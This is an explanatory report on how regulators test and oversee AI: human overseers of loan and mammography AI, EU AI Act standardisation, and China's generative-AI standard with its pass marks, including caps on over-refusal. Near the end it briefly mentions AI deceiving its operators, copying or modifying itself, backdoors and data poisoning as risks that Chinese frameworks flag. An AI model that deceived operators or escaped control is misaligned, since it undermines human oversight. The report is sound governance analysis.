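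The calculation also weights all errors equally, although a default usually costs a bank more than a lost customer. The officer corrects 200 errors and introduces 380, so the changes save the bank money if a corrected error would have cost, on average, more than 1.9 times as much as a new one.

An overseer who reduces errors when checking a poor system can add errors when checking a good one. In *EduPanel*, experts judged AI ratings, about a quarter of which contained planted errors. If each rating had been a yes-or-no decision and the experts had overridden every rating they disagreed with, they would have cut the error rate from about 25% to 21%. With a system that errs in 5% of cases, the same catch and false-alarm rates would raise the error rate from 5% to 12.3%.

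This may help explain an older finding. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, summarise a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI. Decision tasks showed losses, while tasks that involved creating something showed gains. Combinations also tended to show gains where the AI was no better than the people and losses where it was better, since a good AI leaves people few errors to correct and many correct answers to change wrongly.

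Comparing a human-AI team with the AI alone is a demanding test, because the team can outperform an unaided person and still do worse than the AI. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial with fifty physicians. Those with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it scored 74%, but the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the unaided physicians.

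### Breast-cancer screening

The strongest evidence for combining people and AI comes from a Swedish trial, reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). The trial randomly assigned almost 106,000 women to screening with AI support or to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read every examination. Radiologists detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it. In both groups, they correctly cleared 98.5% of the women who did not have cancer, so AI support did not increase false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance. The AI group also needed 44% fewer readings, according to *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025).

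*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes a procedure very different from approving AI outputs one by one. The AI gave every examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10, which reduced the attention spent on low-risk images. The AI also marked suspicious spots on the riskiest 30% or so, but radiologists had to read the images without the marks first. Only readers with more than two years' experience could read alone, and they could refer difficult cases to a meeting where two radiologists decided together.

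A loan officer who sees a score of 35 and a button labelled "confirm" has none of this. But the radiologists could see the risk score from the start and had instructions to recall the women in the top 1% of risk unless the AI was obviously wrong, so their first reading was not fully independent either.

German radiologists made their first judgement more independently of the AI. Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025), in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, studied 463,094 women and found a cancer detection rate 17.6% higher with AI. The system showed a "safety net" alert only if a radiologist had already cleared an examination that the AI classified as highly suspicious, so the AI was in effect overseeing the radiologist. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the 2,233 alerts, which led to 204 cancer diagnoses. The evidence is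 weaker than the Swedish trial's because radiologists chose when to use the AI, although the researchers adjusted for this.

Both studies compared radiologists using AI with radiologists working without it. The Swedish trial had no AI-only group, so it could not test whether a person improves on the AI alone, which is the question raised by laws on human oversight. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study included in the systematic review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, the AI alone found about as many cancers as two radiologists.

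In the German data, the AI tagged 154,891 examinations in its group as normal. Radiologists still recalled 1,905 of these women and found 20 cancers. If all errors count equally, the radiologists made the results much worse, because they added almost 1,900 false alarms and corrected only 20 errors. Most people would probably accept that exchange, since a missed cancer can be fatal and a recall usually means some worry and another examination. The value of a human overseer therefore depends on how much harm each kind of error does, as well as on the number of errors.

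### Green's objection and the replies

Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents and argued that people cannot reliably do what these policies ask of them, and that the policies then make flawed systems look acceptable. Even if the overseer catches few errors, an agency can point out that a human makes the final decision instead of defending an unreliable algorithm. If something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker who signed off on the decision.

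Green proposes "institutional oversight", which would still allow governments to use algorithms and have humans oversee them. An agency would first have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and show evidence that any planned human oversight works. It could use the system only after the public had reviewed and approved that justification.

In a drone experiment reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), overseers who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the drone's crash. Overseers thus seem to notice when their role is nominal. Even so, a loan officer in that position who signs the file may still be held responsible for the decision.

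Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) reply in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that the evidence is mixed and that better design can help. In one design, the system produces a short list of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the list has a single entry, the system decides alone. Otherwise, a person picks from the list. For certain tasks, this gave more accurate decisions than letting the person choose any answer. Researchers writing in The Parliament Magazine add that British child welfare workers have corrected erroneous algorithmic advice. But in the researchers' own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even with an explanation of the algorithm and several rounds of practice. The researchers want the AI Act to require tests of human oversight.

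That is close to what Green asks for, so the two sides disagree less than they first seem to. Green's first step is too sweeping if it means that no arrangement can work. But the second step applies to any untested arrangement, and the AI Act does not require a test. The Act does avoid the crudest version of the problem, because providers must still manage risks and declare accuracy when a human oversees the system. A bank's assessment of the effects on fundamental rights also resembles the written justification Green wants, but it lacks the public approval and the evidence that oversight works.

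### Conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues propose four conditions that an effective overseer must meet. *Causal power* means being able to change the system or its effects. Neither a disconnected stop button nor a right to object that managers always ignore provides it. *Epistemic access* means knowing enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy. *Self-control* means being able to decide on an action and carry it out, which an exhausted or bored person may not manage. *Fitting intentions* means wanting to reduce the risk.

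They argue that the first three conditions are together sufficient for moral responsibility. This partly answers Green's worry about blame. If a bank gives an officer 15 seconds per case and no information about the system's weaknesses, the officer lacks epistemic access, and on this account others bear most of the blame for a missed error. Courts and employers may disagree.

The conditions also help explain the experiments. The bankers in the Joint Research Centre's study had full causal power, since they could choose either applicant, so a stronger override power would not have helped them. They lacked feedback, which is a matter of epistemic access, and some of them had preferences about nationality that did not fit the role. The AI Act's requirements of competence, training and authority mostly concern causal power and epistemic access.

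However, the four conditions are an incomplete test for a regulator. Sterz and colleagues count an overseer's knowledge as sufficient if it is enough to achieve the aims of the oversight, so someone still has to measure how well the overseer performs.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to this. It defines human oversight as a deliberate activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a particular task, and judges oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. It distinguishes three increasingly demanding achievements. In handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits. In error detection, the person finds bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In synergy, the person also leaves good outputs alone, up to the point where the person and the AI together do better than either alone. The loan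 officer in the worked example achieves some error detection but falls well short of synergy.

The framework also divides oversight into layers. Real-time oversight deals with individual outputs, as the loan officer does. Systemic oversight looks at many outputs together and can lead to retraining or redesign, while compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. The distinction matters most for discrimination, which usually shows only across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues offer a definition, a template for documenting oversight arrangements and a list of open problems, but they do not test whether organisations that use the template catch more errors.

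### What a regulator could measure

The detection rate on planted errors is the most informative measurement, but a test also needs correct outputs. If an officer corrects 40 of 100 planted errors, a regulator cannot tell from this alone whether the officer is useful. Suppose the test also contains 1,000 correct decisions and the officer overrides 40 of them. The officer's true rate of wrong overrides then probably lies between about 3% and 5%, above the 2.1% at which this officer would break even. The regulator should combine these rates with the system's error rate in normal use, because a test with many planted errors makes overriding look more valuable than it is. A bank can build such a test from past loans whose outcome it knows, though these loans provide less evidence about wrongful refusals.

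Override rates are much easier to collect and to misread. The officer in the worked example makes 580 overrides in 10,000 decisions, a rate of 5.8%. Another officer could have the same rate after correcting 400 errors and wrongly overriding only 180 correct decisions, which would bring the final error rate down to 2.8%. A rate near zero or a sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to look more closely.

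Time per case helps to interpret these figures. In the German screening study, the software recorded a median of 16 seconds for examinations the AI had tagged as normal, 30 seconds for unclassified ones and 99 seconds for those in the safety net. The radiologists evidently slowed down when the AI suggested that they had missed something. If a loan officer spends 16 seconds on every application regardless of its score, the review is probably superficial.

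Regulators could ask for workload figures too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), experts had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 student answers, less than 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. A bank could report how many cases each officer reviews in a shift, and compare the share of planted errors officers catch in the first and last hours.

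## The European Union's attempt to turn safety into technical standards

The AI Act requires the provider to measure the system that a bank's loan officers oversee, but no article requires the bank to count the errors those officers catch. Under Article 9, the provider must set "probabilistic" thresholds before testing. The Act does not define "probabilistic", but it probably means that a threshold should allow for chance. For example, the test might have to show with 95% confidence that the system identifies at least 55% of future defaulters. Setting the thresholds first matters because a provider that has already seen the results can choose thresholds the system has passed.

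Article 9 also sets an order for dealing with risks. The provider must first remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for those that remain, and inform deployers and, where appropriate, train them. The remaining risk must be acceptable, both for each hazard and overall. For example, a credit-scoring firm might drop postcodes from its model to avoid disadvantaging ethnic minorities, but find that some disadvantage remains because income and address history carry similar information. It would then have to decide whether the remaining disadvantage is acceptable.

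Article 15 covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. A robust system copes with errors and inconsistencies, such as a yearly income typed into the monthly field. If the system keeps learning after sale, the provider must also limit the risk that the system's biased outputs are used to train it further. Cybersecurity includes resistance to attacks specific to AI, such as planting false examples in the training data.

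No single error rate would suit credit scoring, exam marking and border control, and the Act leaves the provider to set the figures. A market surveillance authority can later judge a provider's threshold too lenient, but the law contains no number it can cite. The EU planned to use technical standards to narrow the provider's choice.

### From a request to a legal presumption

Since 1985, the EU has regulated many products by writing essential requirements into law and leaving private standards bodies to work out the technical details. The European Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed, and revised the request in June 2025. The Commission's *General FAQ* lists ten areas the request covers, including risk management, data quality, logging, accuracy and cybersecurity.

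A joint committee of the two bodies, JTC 21, writes the drafts. Its experts join through their national standards bodies. European Commission officials attend as observers and explain the law but do not draft. The Commission later told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that about a dozen officials had reviewed all the drafts in February 2025 and found problems with how detailed the requirements were and how the standards fitted together.

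A finished draft goes to public enquiry, in which anyone can comment and the national bodies vote. To be approved, it needs votes from enough of these bodies, which must also represent enough of the population. A second, formal vote normally follows. After publication, the Commission checks the standard against a list of criteria, including that the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices and the tests should be reproducible. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal. The European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission may then restrict or withdraw the citation.

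Citation creates the presumption of conformity, which shifts the burden of proof to the supervisor. A provider normally has to show the supervisor that its credit score is accurate enough, but if it has followed a cited accuracy standard, the supervisor has to prove that the score is not. Each standard will have an annex listing the legal requirements it covers, and the presumption applies only to those. Following a standard is voluntary, but few companies will want to give up the presumption.

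### When a standard replaces an outside examiner

Providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own systems, whether or not they apply harmonised standards. But providers of face-recognition software may assess their own software only if they have fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications written by the Commission. Otherwise, a notified body must assess it.

Products such as medical devices follow the assessment procedure in their own product law. Some of these laws let a manufacturer skip outside assessment if it follows harmonised standards. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, keeps that option for products containing high-risk AI, but only if the manufacturer has also applied harmonised standards or common specifications for all the Act's technical requirements, from risk management to cybersecurity. The only AI standard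 that the Commission has cited so far does not help manufacturers qualify, because it covers quality management, which the Act treats as a duty of the company and lists separately from those requirements.

The regulation lets outside assessors (notified bodies) that already examine products under other EU laws assess the AI in those products too, provided their existing approval covers certain requirements of the AI Act. They have until 28 January 2028 to apply for approval under the Act itself.

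### The missed deadlines and the Digital Omnibus

CEN and CENELEC missed the Commission's first deadline, in April 2025, and its replacement, which the European Parliament's research service gives as August 2025. The duties for high-risk systems were due to start on 2 August 2026, and companies risked having to meet them without the standards.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. Under the proposal, the high-risk duties would have begun some months after the Commission declared that adequate standards or other support were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Parliament and the Council kept the two final dates but dropped the link to standards and other support. The resulting regulation, dated 8 July 2026, came into force on 27 July.

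The regulation's preamble attributes the delay to late standards and to member states that were slow to set up their authorities. It cites legal certainty and the avoidance of further delays as reasons for the Commission to have standards and guidance ready in time. Both aims also favour a fixed date, though the preamble doesn't make that case directly. If the date had depended on when the standards were ready, a bank ordering a scoring system in 2026 could not have known which rules would apply on delivery. The Commission would also have controlled when the law took effect, since it judges whether the standards are adequate. Companies whose employees help write the standards would have gained time from every delay. The drawback of a fixed date is that the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standards are late again, unless legislators postpone the duties a second time.

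The postponement will also have effects after it ends. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the duties start may keep selling the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design stays unchanged. A credit-scoring product launched in November 2027 could therefore stay outside the rules for years. Large AI models change too often to benefit much from this, but a simple scoring formula may change rarely enough to do so.

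### One finished standard and many drafts

The quality-management standard, EN 18286, was the first to go to a vote, and it failed. The European Trade Union Confederation's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) reports that the draft fell short on both the number of members in favour and the population they represent, and that the enquiry produced 1,288 comments. That ruled out skipping the formal vote, a shortcut CEN and CENELEC had introduced a few months earlier. The committee revised the text, and the national bodies approved it in a vote that closed on 11 June, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The Commission's decision to cite the standard took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation.

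EN 18286 sets out how a provider should organise its work, including governance, control over each stage of a system's life, and documentation. It supports compliance with Article 17, which requires a quality management system. A firm could follow the standard completely, with careful records of who approved which test, and still sell a credit score that misses most defaulters. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* therefore seems to exaggerate when it says "This standard changes everything". The records would at least help an inspector find out how the firm chose its pass mark.

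ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, already existed when this work began. The Commission rejected it for Article 17 because its definition of risk and its overall objective differ fundamentally from those of the AI Act. The Act defines risk by the probability and severity of harm, whereas international management standards generally define it as the effect of uncertainty, usually on an organisation's own objectives. Under that definition, a bank could treat discrimination mainly as a danger to its reputation.

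The other standards are some way behind, and all those in the table were still in development in October. The table combines Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) with a list in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) from Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's official standards portal. Both sources date from July.

| Subject | Draft | Article | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | 9 | Public enquiry until 30 July |
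| Data quality | prEN 18284 | 10 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | 10 | With the Commission; enquiry expected in September |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | 12 | Public enquiry until 20 August |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | 13 | In development |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | 15 | Enquiry finished; new vote to follow |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | 15 | Public enquiry until 30 July |
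| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | 43 | In development |

A separate part of the prEN 18229 series covers human oversight. The logging draft covers the records a system keeps automatically, and the transparency draft covers what a provider must tell deployers. The risk-management draft probably matters most, because it covers risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety, and contains methods for judging whether a provider's measures reduce those risks to an acceptable level. Its published scope mentions methods but not figures.

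In February, ETUC described part 2 of the prEN 18229 series as a standard on accuracy and robustness. By July, that number had been given to a transparency standard, and Luxembourg's list of major projects had no general accuracy standard. It included only the one for computer vision and some international work on language processing and classification. The general draft may have been waiting for a new number, but a credit-scoring provider looking for help with Article 15 would have found little.

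EN 18286 took about eight and a half months from the end of its enquiry to its citation. At that pace, the Commission would cite the risk-management standard in April 2027. If the enquiries on bias and data quality close around the end of 2026, it would cite those two standards in September 2027, less than three months before the duties begin. Drafts that pass at the first attempt could be cited sooner, but providers need time to redesign and retest their systems after reading the final text.

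### From "appropriate" accuracy to a test

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) try to fill the gap by dividing the Act's duties into eleven requirements and listing ways to verify each one. They label each method as either a control, which examines procedures and safeguards, or a test, which examines how the system behaves. They also note whether it applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. They illustrate the scheme by applying it to a system at the vehicle maker Scania that looks for cyberattacks on a vehicle's internal network.

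Of the 66 methods that Buscemi and colleagues map, 53 are controls and only 13 are tests. All seven methods for human oversight are controls. An assessor would confirm that a person can take over from the system, but would not measure whether that person notices its errors. Even some of the tests mostly involve checking whether the provider has run a test. For resistance to attacks, for example, the assessor examines whether somebody carries out adversarial testing. Buscemi and colleagues call their mapping neither prescriptive nor exhaustive, and another team might find more tests. But the mapping draws on standards, audit manuals and the scientific literature, so the imbalance probably reflects more than their own preferences.

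The only accuracy test they name is calibration, which means that the system's stated confidence matches what happens. Among 1,000 applicants to whom a calibrated system gives a 90% chance of repayment, about 900 will repay. Calibration is useful but not enough. A system that gives each of the 10,000 past borrowers, of whom 500 defaulted, a 95% chance of repayment is perfectly calibrated but identifies no defaulters.

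For a fuller test, the provider would first decide what counts as an error, perhaps by defining a default as a payment more than 90 days late within two years of the loan. It would then choose metrics, perhaps the share of defaulters the system identifies and the share of reliable borrowers it wrongly flags, and set a pass mark for each, say at least 55% for the first and at most 5% for the second. Finally, it would run the system on past loans kept out of the training data.

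The earlier system identified 300 of the 500 defaulters (60%) and wrongly flagged 400 of the 9,500 reliable borrowers (4.2%). The provider can be 95% confident that the true detection rate is above about 56%, and the rate of wrong flags stays below 5% after allowing for chance, so the system meets both thresholds. With a sample a tenth of the size, the system might identify 30 of 50 defaulters, again 60%, but the provider could then be confident only of a rate above about 48%, and the system would fail. A "probabilistic" threshold therefore requires a provider to collect enough data, which a plain percentage would not.

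The average can also hide poor performance for one group. If 40 of the 500 defaulters were self-employed and the system identified only 12 of them, its rate would be 30% for this group and 63% for the other defaulters.

A standard could specify much of this procedure, including the definition of default, the metrics, the confidence level and the groups to report separately. Results from different providers would then be comparable, and a supervisor could repeat the test. The pass mark is harder to set. If the provider had chosen 65% instead of 55%, the same system would have failed, and a stricter system that caught more defaulters would usually turn away more people who would have repaid. Leaving the mark entirely to the provider would be hard to reconcile with the Commission's wish to leave no room for arbitrary choices, but the engineers who write a standard have no special authority to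 decide how many creditworthy people a bank may refuse.

### The dispute over who decides

Supporters of standards usually argue that engineers know better than legislators how AI systems fail, and that a committee can update a test method faster because it doesn't need new legislation. The European Commission told the Ombudsman that turning legal requirements into specifications takes highly technical people and industry expertise. It also found it reasonable for companies to participate actively, since they are the main users of the standards. The argument about speed looks weaker now that three and a half years have passed and only one standard has been cited.

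Critics object first to using technical standards for moral questions. Standards for lift cables raise few such questions, but the AI Act also protects fundamental rights. The European Commission (2025) conceded that this "might appear as a new challenge" in a product-safety law. The consumer organisation BEUC had already argued in *For a standardisation governance act* (2024) that EU legislation should not rely on standards to define ethical values or fundamental rights.

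The measurement of bias shows why some critics worry about standards committees making value judgements. Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,800 borrowers, with a default rate of 5% in the first and 10% in the second. A system sorts them into a low-risk class, where 2% default, and a high-risk class, where 20% default. These rates are the same for both groups, so being classed as high-risk means the same thing for everyone, which is one common idea of fairness. But the system puts 300 people from the first group in the high-risk class and 800 from the second. Among borrowers who repay, that includes 14% of the first group and 40% of the second, which violates another common idea of fairness, that error rates should be equal. When default rates differ between groups, an imperfect system generally can't satisfy both ideas. Statistics can't settle which matters more, so if the bias standard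 prescribes one measure, the committee that writes it will have made that choice.

That makes the committee's membership important. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the Ombudsman that a few large companies dominate the committee. The Commission replied that, in a 2025 survey, civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts made up more than half of the committee's experts. But only 146 of the 195 eligible participants responded. If the other 49 all work for industry, the share could be as low as 38%.

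A headcount is also a poor measure of influence, which depends on who has time for years of meetings. At a standards event in January 2026, ETUC (2026) complained that only "professional" standardisers have the resources to take part. The confederation can affect a vote only through national bodies, and it does not have an expert in each of the 34. It said its formal right to give an opinion has "limited teeth". The law firm CMS reports a further criticism, that the shortcuts of October 2025 concentrate the drafting in a smaller group and weaken consensus. However, the organisation that represents small businesses leads the working group for risk management and quality management, and the failure of the first EN 18286 draft suggests that national bodies do not approve texts without scrutiny.

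Outsiders cannot easily judge any of this. The standards bodies' code of conduct forbids participants to reveal, without consent, who else took part or whom those people represent, and the Commission says it holds no record of the experts' employers. Many standards also cost money. In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justified disclosing the ones at issue. The Commission reads this as applying only after citation, so it must now disclose EN 18286 on request, but it will keep working papers and minutes confidential to protect the standards bodies' commercial interests. The public can comment during the enquiry, though by then the committee has made most of its choices. In *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market*, the EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society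 groups, calls for easier access to standards and clearer governance of the committees.

The European Ombudsman closed the case on 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and concluded that the Commission's review of finished standards is substantive, but encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency. That seems about right. The Commission can catch a standard that contradicts the Act, but it has little to compare a standard with where the Act says only "appropriate" or "acceptable".

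The Commission could instead write common specifications itself, which would give providers the same presumption of conformity. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so and was considering guidance to fill the gaps. With common specifications, identifiable public officials would at least be responsible for the value judgements.

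## China's numerical pass marks for generative AI services

China has come closer than any other major AI power to writing test scores into regulation for generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or video. A national standard in force since November 2025 requires a chatbot's developer to test it with at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be free of the 31 risks listed in the standard. The EU has so far let providers choose the figures in its accuracy rules.

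### The Interim Measures and the filing duty

The legal basis for the pass marks is the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). Seven Chinese central government departments issued the measures, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), and they took effect that August. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China, but not to companies that only research a model or use it internally. They therefore cover a chatbot that answers customers on a bank's website, but not the bank's credit scores.

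The Measures set duties for providers but contain no test scores. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", forbids content such as incitement to overturn the socialist system, and calls for "effective measures" against discrimination and inaccuracy. Article 9 makes the provider responsible as the producer of the content, so it can't easily blame the user. A provider that discovers illegal content must stop and remove it, retrain the model and report to the authorities. In serious cases the authorities can suspend the service.

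Article 17 also requires services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization" to undergo a security assessment and file with the regulator. In practice, this covers nearly all public chatbots and image generators, according to the pseudonymous writer Bit Wise in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*. Bit Wise studied official documents and interviewed Chinese lawyers who had guided companies through the process in 2024.

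Companies already had to file recommendation algorithms within ten working days after launch. For public generative AI, the regulator added a more demanding procedure. The company submits a self-assessment, its rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and its test questions. It also gives officials accounts so that they or their contractors can question the model before launch. Officials can send the model back for more training several times.

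Scholars disagree about what to call this process. Angela Zhang wrote that many companies merely register their assessments, while Matt Sheehan described something close to licensing, in which regulators withhold acceptance until they are satisfied with the model. For public chatbots, Sheehan's description fits the lawyers' accounts better.

### From technical document to national standard

The national standard takes its main figures from *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024) by TC260, China's committee for cybersecurity standards. In that document (TC260-003), which followed a preliminary draft of October 2023, TC260 told companies to submit an assessment report when they file. A draft national standard followed in May 2024, with comments open until 22 July (Geopolitechs, *What's in China's new national standard on GAI service safety?*, 2024).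 The State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the final version, GB/T 45654-2025, as *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025).

The "T" means the standard is recommended, not legally binding. But the standard supports the filing process, so a company that ignores it would have to persuade the regulator in some other way. Complying also gives a company less legal benefit than in the EU, where following a harmonised standard shifts the burden of proof. Chinese officials can run their own tests and still refuse to accept a compliant company's filing.

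The 2024 document, TC260-003, put its main figures among its requirements. The final standard keeps these figures but leaves only two thresholds in its main text, the 90% pass rate for answers and a 5% limit on bad material in a data source. It moves the others to an appendix "for reference". It also drops the rule that three responsible people, including the company's legal representative, must sign a self-assessment.

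Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard, along with universities and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security, so companies influence the rules in China too. However, the Chinese standard lists its drafters, whereas the European standards bodies forbid participants from revealing one another's names without consent.

### How the test works

The 31 risks fall into five groups. Eight concern "socialist core values" and include subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are forms of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven are violations of personal rights such as privacy. The last two, gross inaccuracy and unhelpfulness, matter mainly for services in sensitive fields such as medicine and finance.

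Before collecting training data from a source, such as a website, the provider samples the source and rejects it if more than 5% of the content is illegal or "unhealthy". After collection, the provider samples the data again, filters all of it, and then checks what remains. Once the model is trained, the provider tests its answers and refusals.

| What the provider checks | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
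|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions from a bank of at least 2,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions from the same bank | At least 90% acceptable |
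| Questions the model should refuse | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 300 from a bank of at least 500 | At most 5% refused |

The software check on training data has a higher pass mark than the human check, presumably because keyword lists and classifiers miss things that a person would notice. But the provider may use the same tools to filter the data and to test it, which leaves the human check as the only independent one. If the provider removes everything its classifier flags and then runs the classifier again, the data will score close to 100% however much the classifier missed.

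The provider itself writes the question bank and the rules for deciding whether an answer contains a risk. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. The provider updates it at least monthly.

The two refusal tests work well together. A chatbot that refused everything would do very well on most of the other tests, because a refusal rarely contains a listed risk, but it would fail the last test, in which a model may refuse at most 15 of 300 questions it should answer. Those questions cover China's political system, history and culture, among other subjects, so a developer can't simply train a model to avoid talking about China.

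### What a 90% pass rate says about daily use

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 sampled answers are acceptable. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 1,000) ≈ 0.019,

or about two percentage points. The model's true pass rate on questions of this kind therefore probably lies between 88% and 92%. (If the bank contains only 2,000 questions, the sample covers half of it, and the margin for the bank as a whole shrinks to about 1.3 points.)

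The standard does not account for this uncertainty. A model with a true rate of 89% would pass the manual check about one time in six, and a model with a true rate of 91% would fail it about one time in eight. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at least 90%, a provider would need about 916 acceptable answers.

The larger problem is that the test questions all concern the listed risks, while most users want something like a recipe or help with a spreadsheet. China had 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, according to China Daily's *China records sharp rise in number of generative AI users* (2026). The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* (2026) reports 746 million calls a day to the models of the city's key companies. Because users' questions differ from the test questions, a 10% failure rate on the test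 does not mean that those models give about 75 million unacceptable answers a day.

If one call in 1,000 resembled the test questions, there would be 746,000 such calls a day and about 75,000 unacceptable answers, before any filtering. Allowing for the margin of error, the number of unacceptable answers would be between roughly 60,000 and 89,000. If only one call in 100,000 resembled the test questions, there would be about 750 unacceptable answers a day. The unknown share of risky questions therefore affects the estimate far more than the sampling error does. Providers could estimate that share from a random sample of real conversations, but not from a larger test. They must monitor their services after launch, but the standard sets no pass mark for the results.

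The tests can also miss rare failures. If a model gives a disastrous answer to one risky question in 10,000, a test of 1,000 questions will miss this about 90% of the time. With 746,000 risky questions a day, the model would give about 75 disastrous answers.

The pass rate is also an average over all 31 risks, with no minimum for any of them. In a bank of 2,000 questions, a provider could include just 20 on each of nine risks, such as privacy, defamation and copyright, that fall outside the political and discrimination groups. A model that failed all 180 of these questions and passed the rest would score 91%.

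The 90% pass mark applies to the model's direct output, which is not always what users see. In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) sent 80 sensitive queries to five popular chatbots, including DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, with each query in English, simplified Chinese and traditional Chinese. They found filters outside the models that blocked questions, answers and search results. The filters blocked questions very consistently but answers much less so, and some nearly complete answers reached the user's computer without appearing in the browser. Users therefore probably see fewer forbidden answers than the model's score implies. They may also meet more refusals, since the 5% limit on refusals applies to the model and not to the filters around it.

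### Political control and dangerous capabilities

The Chinese word *anquan* can mean both safety and security, and the standard uses it broadly. Some of its requirements would be familiar to engineers anywhere, such as checking models for backdoors and separating the training environment from the one that serves users. Its rules against discrimination and privacy violations have counterparts in Europe. Providers must also label generated images and videos.

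The tests nevertheless give most weight to political content and discrimination. These two groups account for at least 850 of the 1,130 questions that the standard allocates to particular risks. The refusal test covers only these groups, as do the minimum contents of the keyword library, which providers update weekly. Bit Wise's explainer on the draft, *China's GenAI Content Security Standard*, called political censorship the standard's "bottom line". A truthful answer about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre would probably fail, while the standard lists gross scientific errors as a risk only for services in sensitive fields.

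None of the tests measures whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, or whether it could deceive its operators. A question about weapons might fall under terrorism or other illegal content, but a refusal shows only that the model declined the question as worded. It does not show how much the model could help a user who got around the refusal.

In the 2024 document, TC260 told providers to pay attention to AI that might deceive people, copy or modify itself, write malware or create biological or chemical weapons. This instruction had no test attached, and the final standard omits it.

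Chinese work on these risks has continued outside the filing standard. In July 2025, Shanghai AI Laboratory, which helped draft TC260-003, and the consultancy Concordia AI published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*. It proposes "red lines" that developers should not cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, for risks such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. That September, Chinese cybersecurity bodies released version 2.0 of the *AI Safety Governance Framework*, which also covers weapons knowledge and loss of human control. Both frameworks are voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, adds the law's first mention of AI and calls for better risk monitoring, but sets no pass marks.

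### Filing in practice

By 31 October 2026, companies had completed filings for 1,245 generative AI services, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's November notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that call a model already on file, under a lighter procedure. A bank could register a chatbot built on such a model this way, but would have to display the model's name and filing number.

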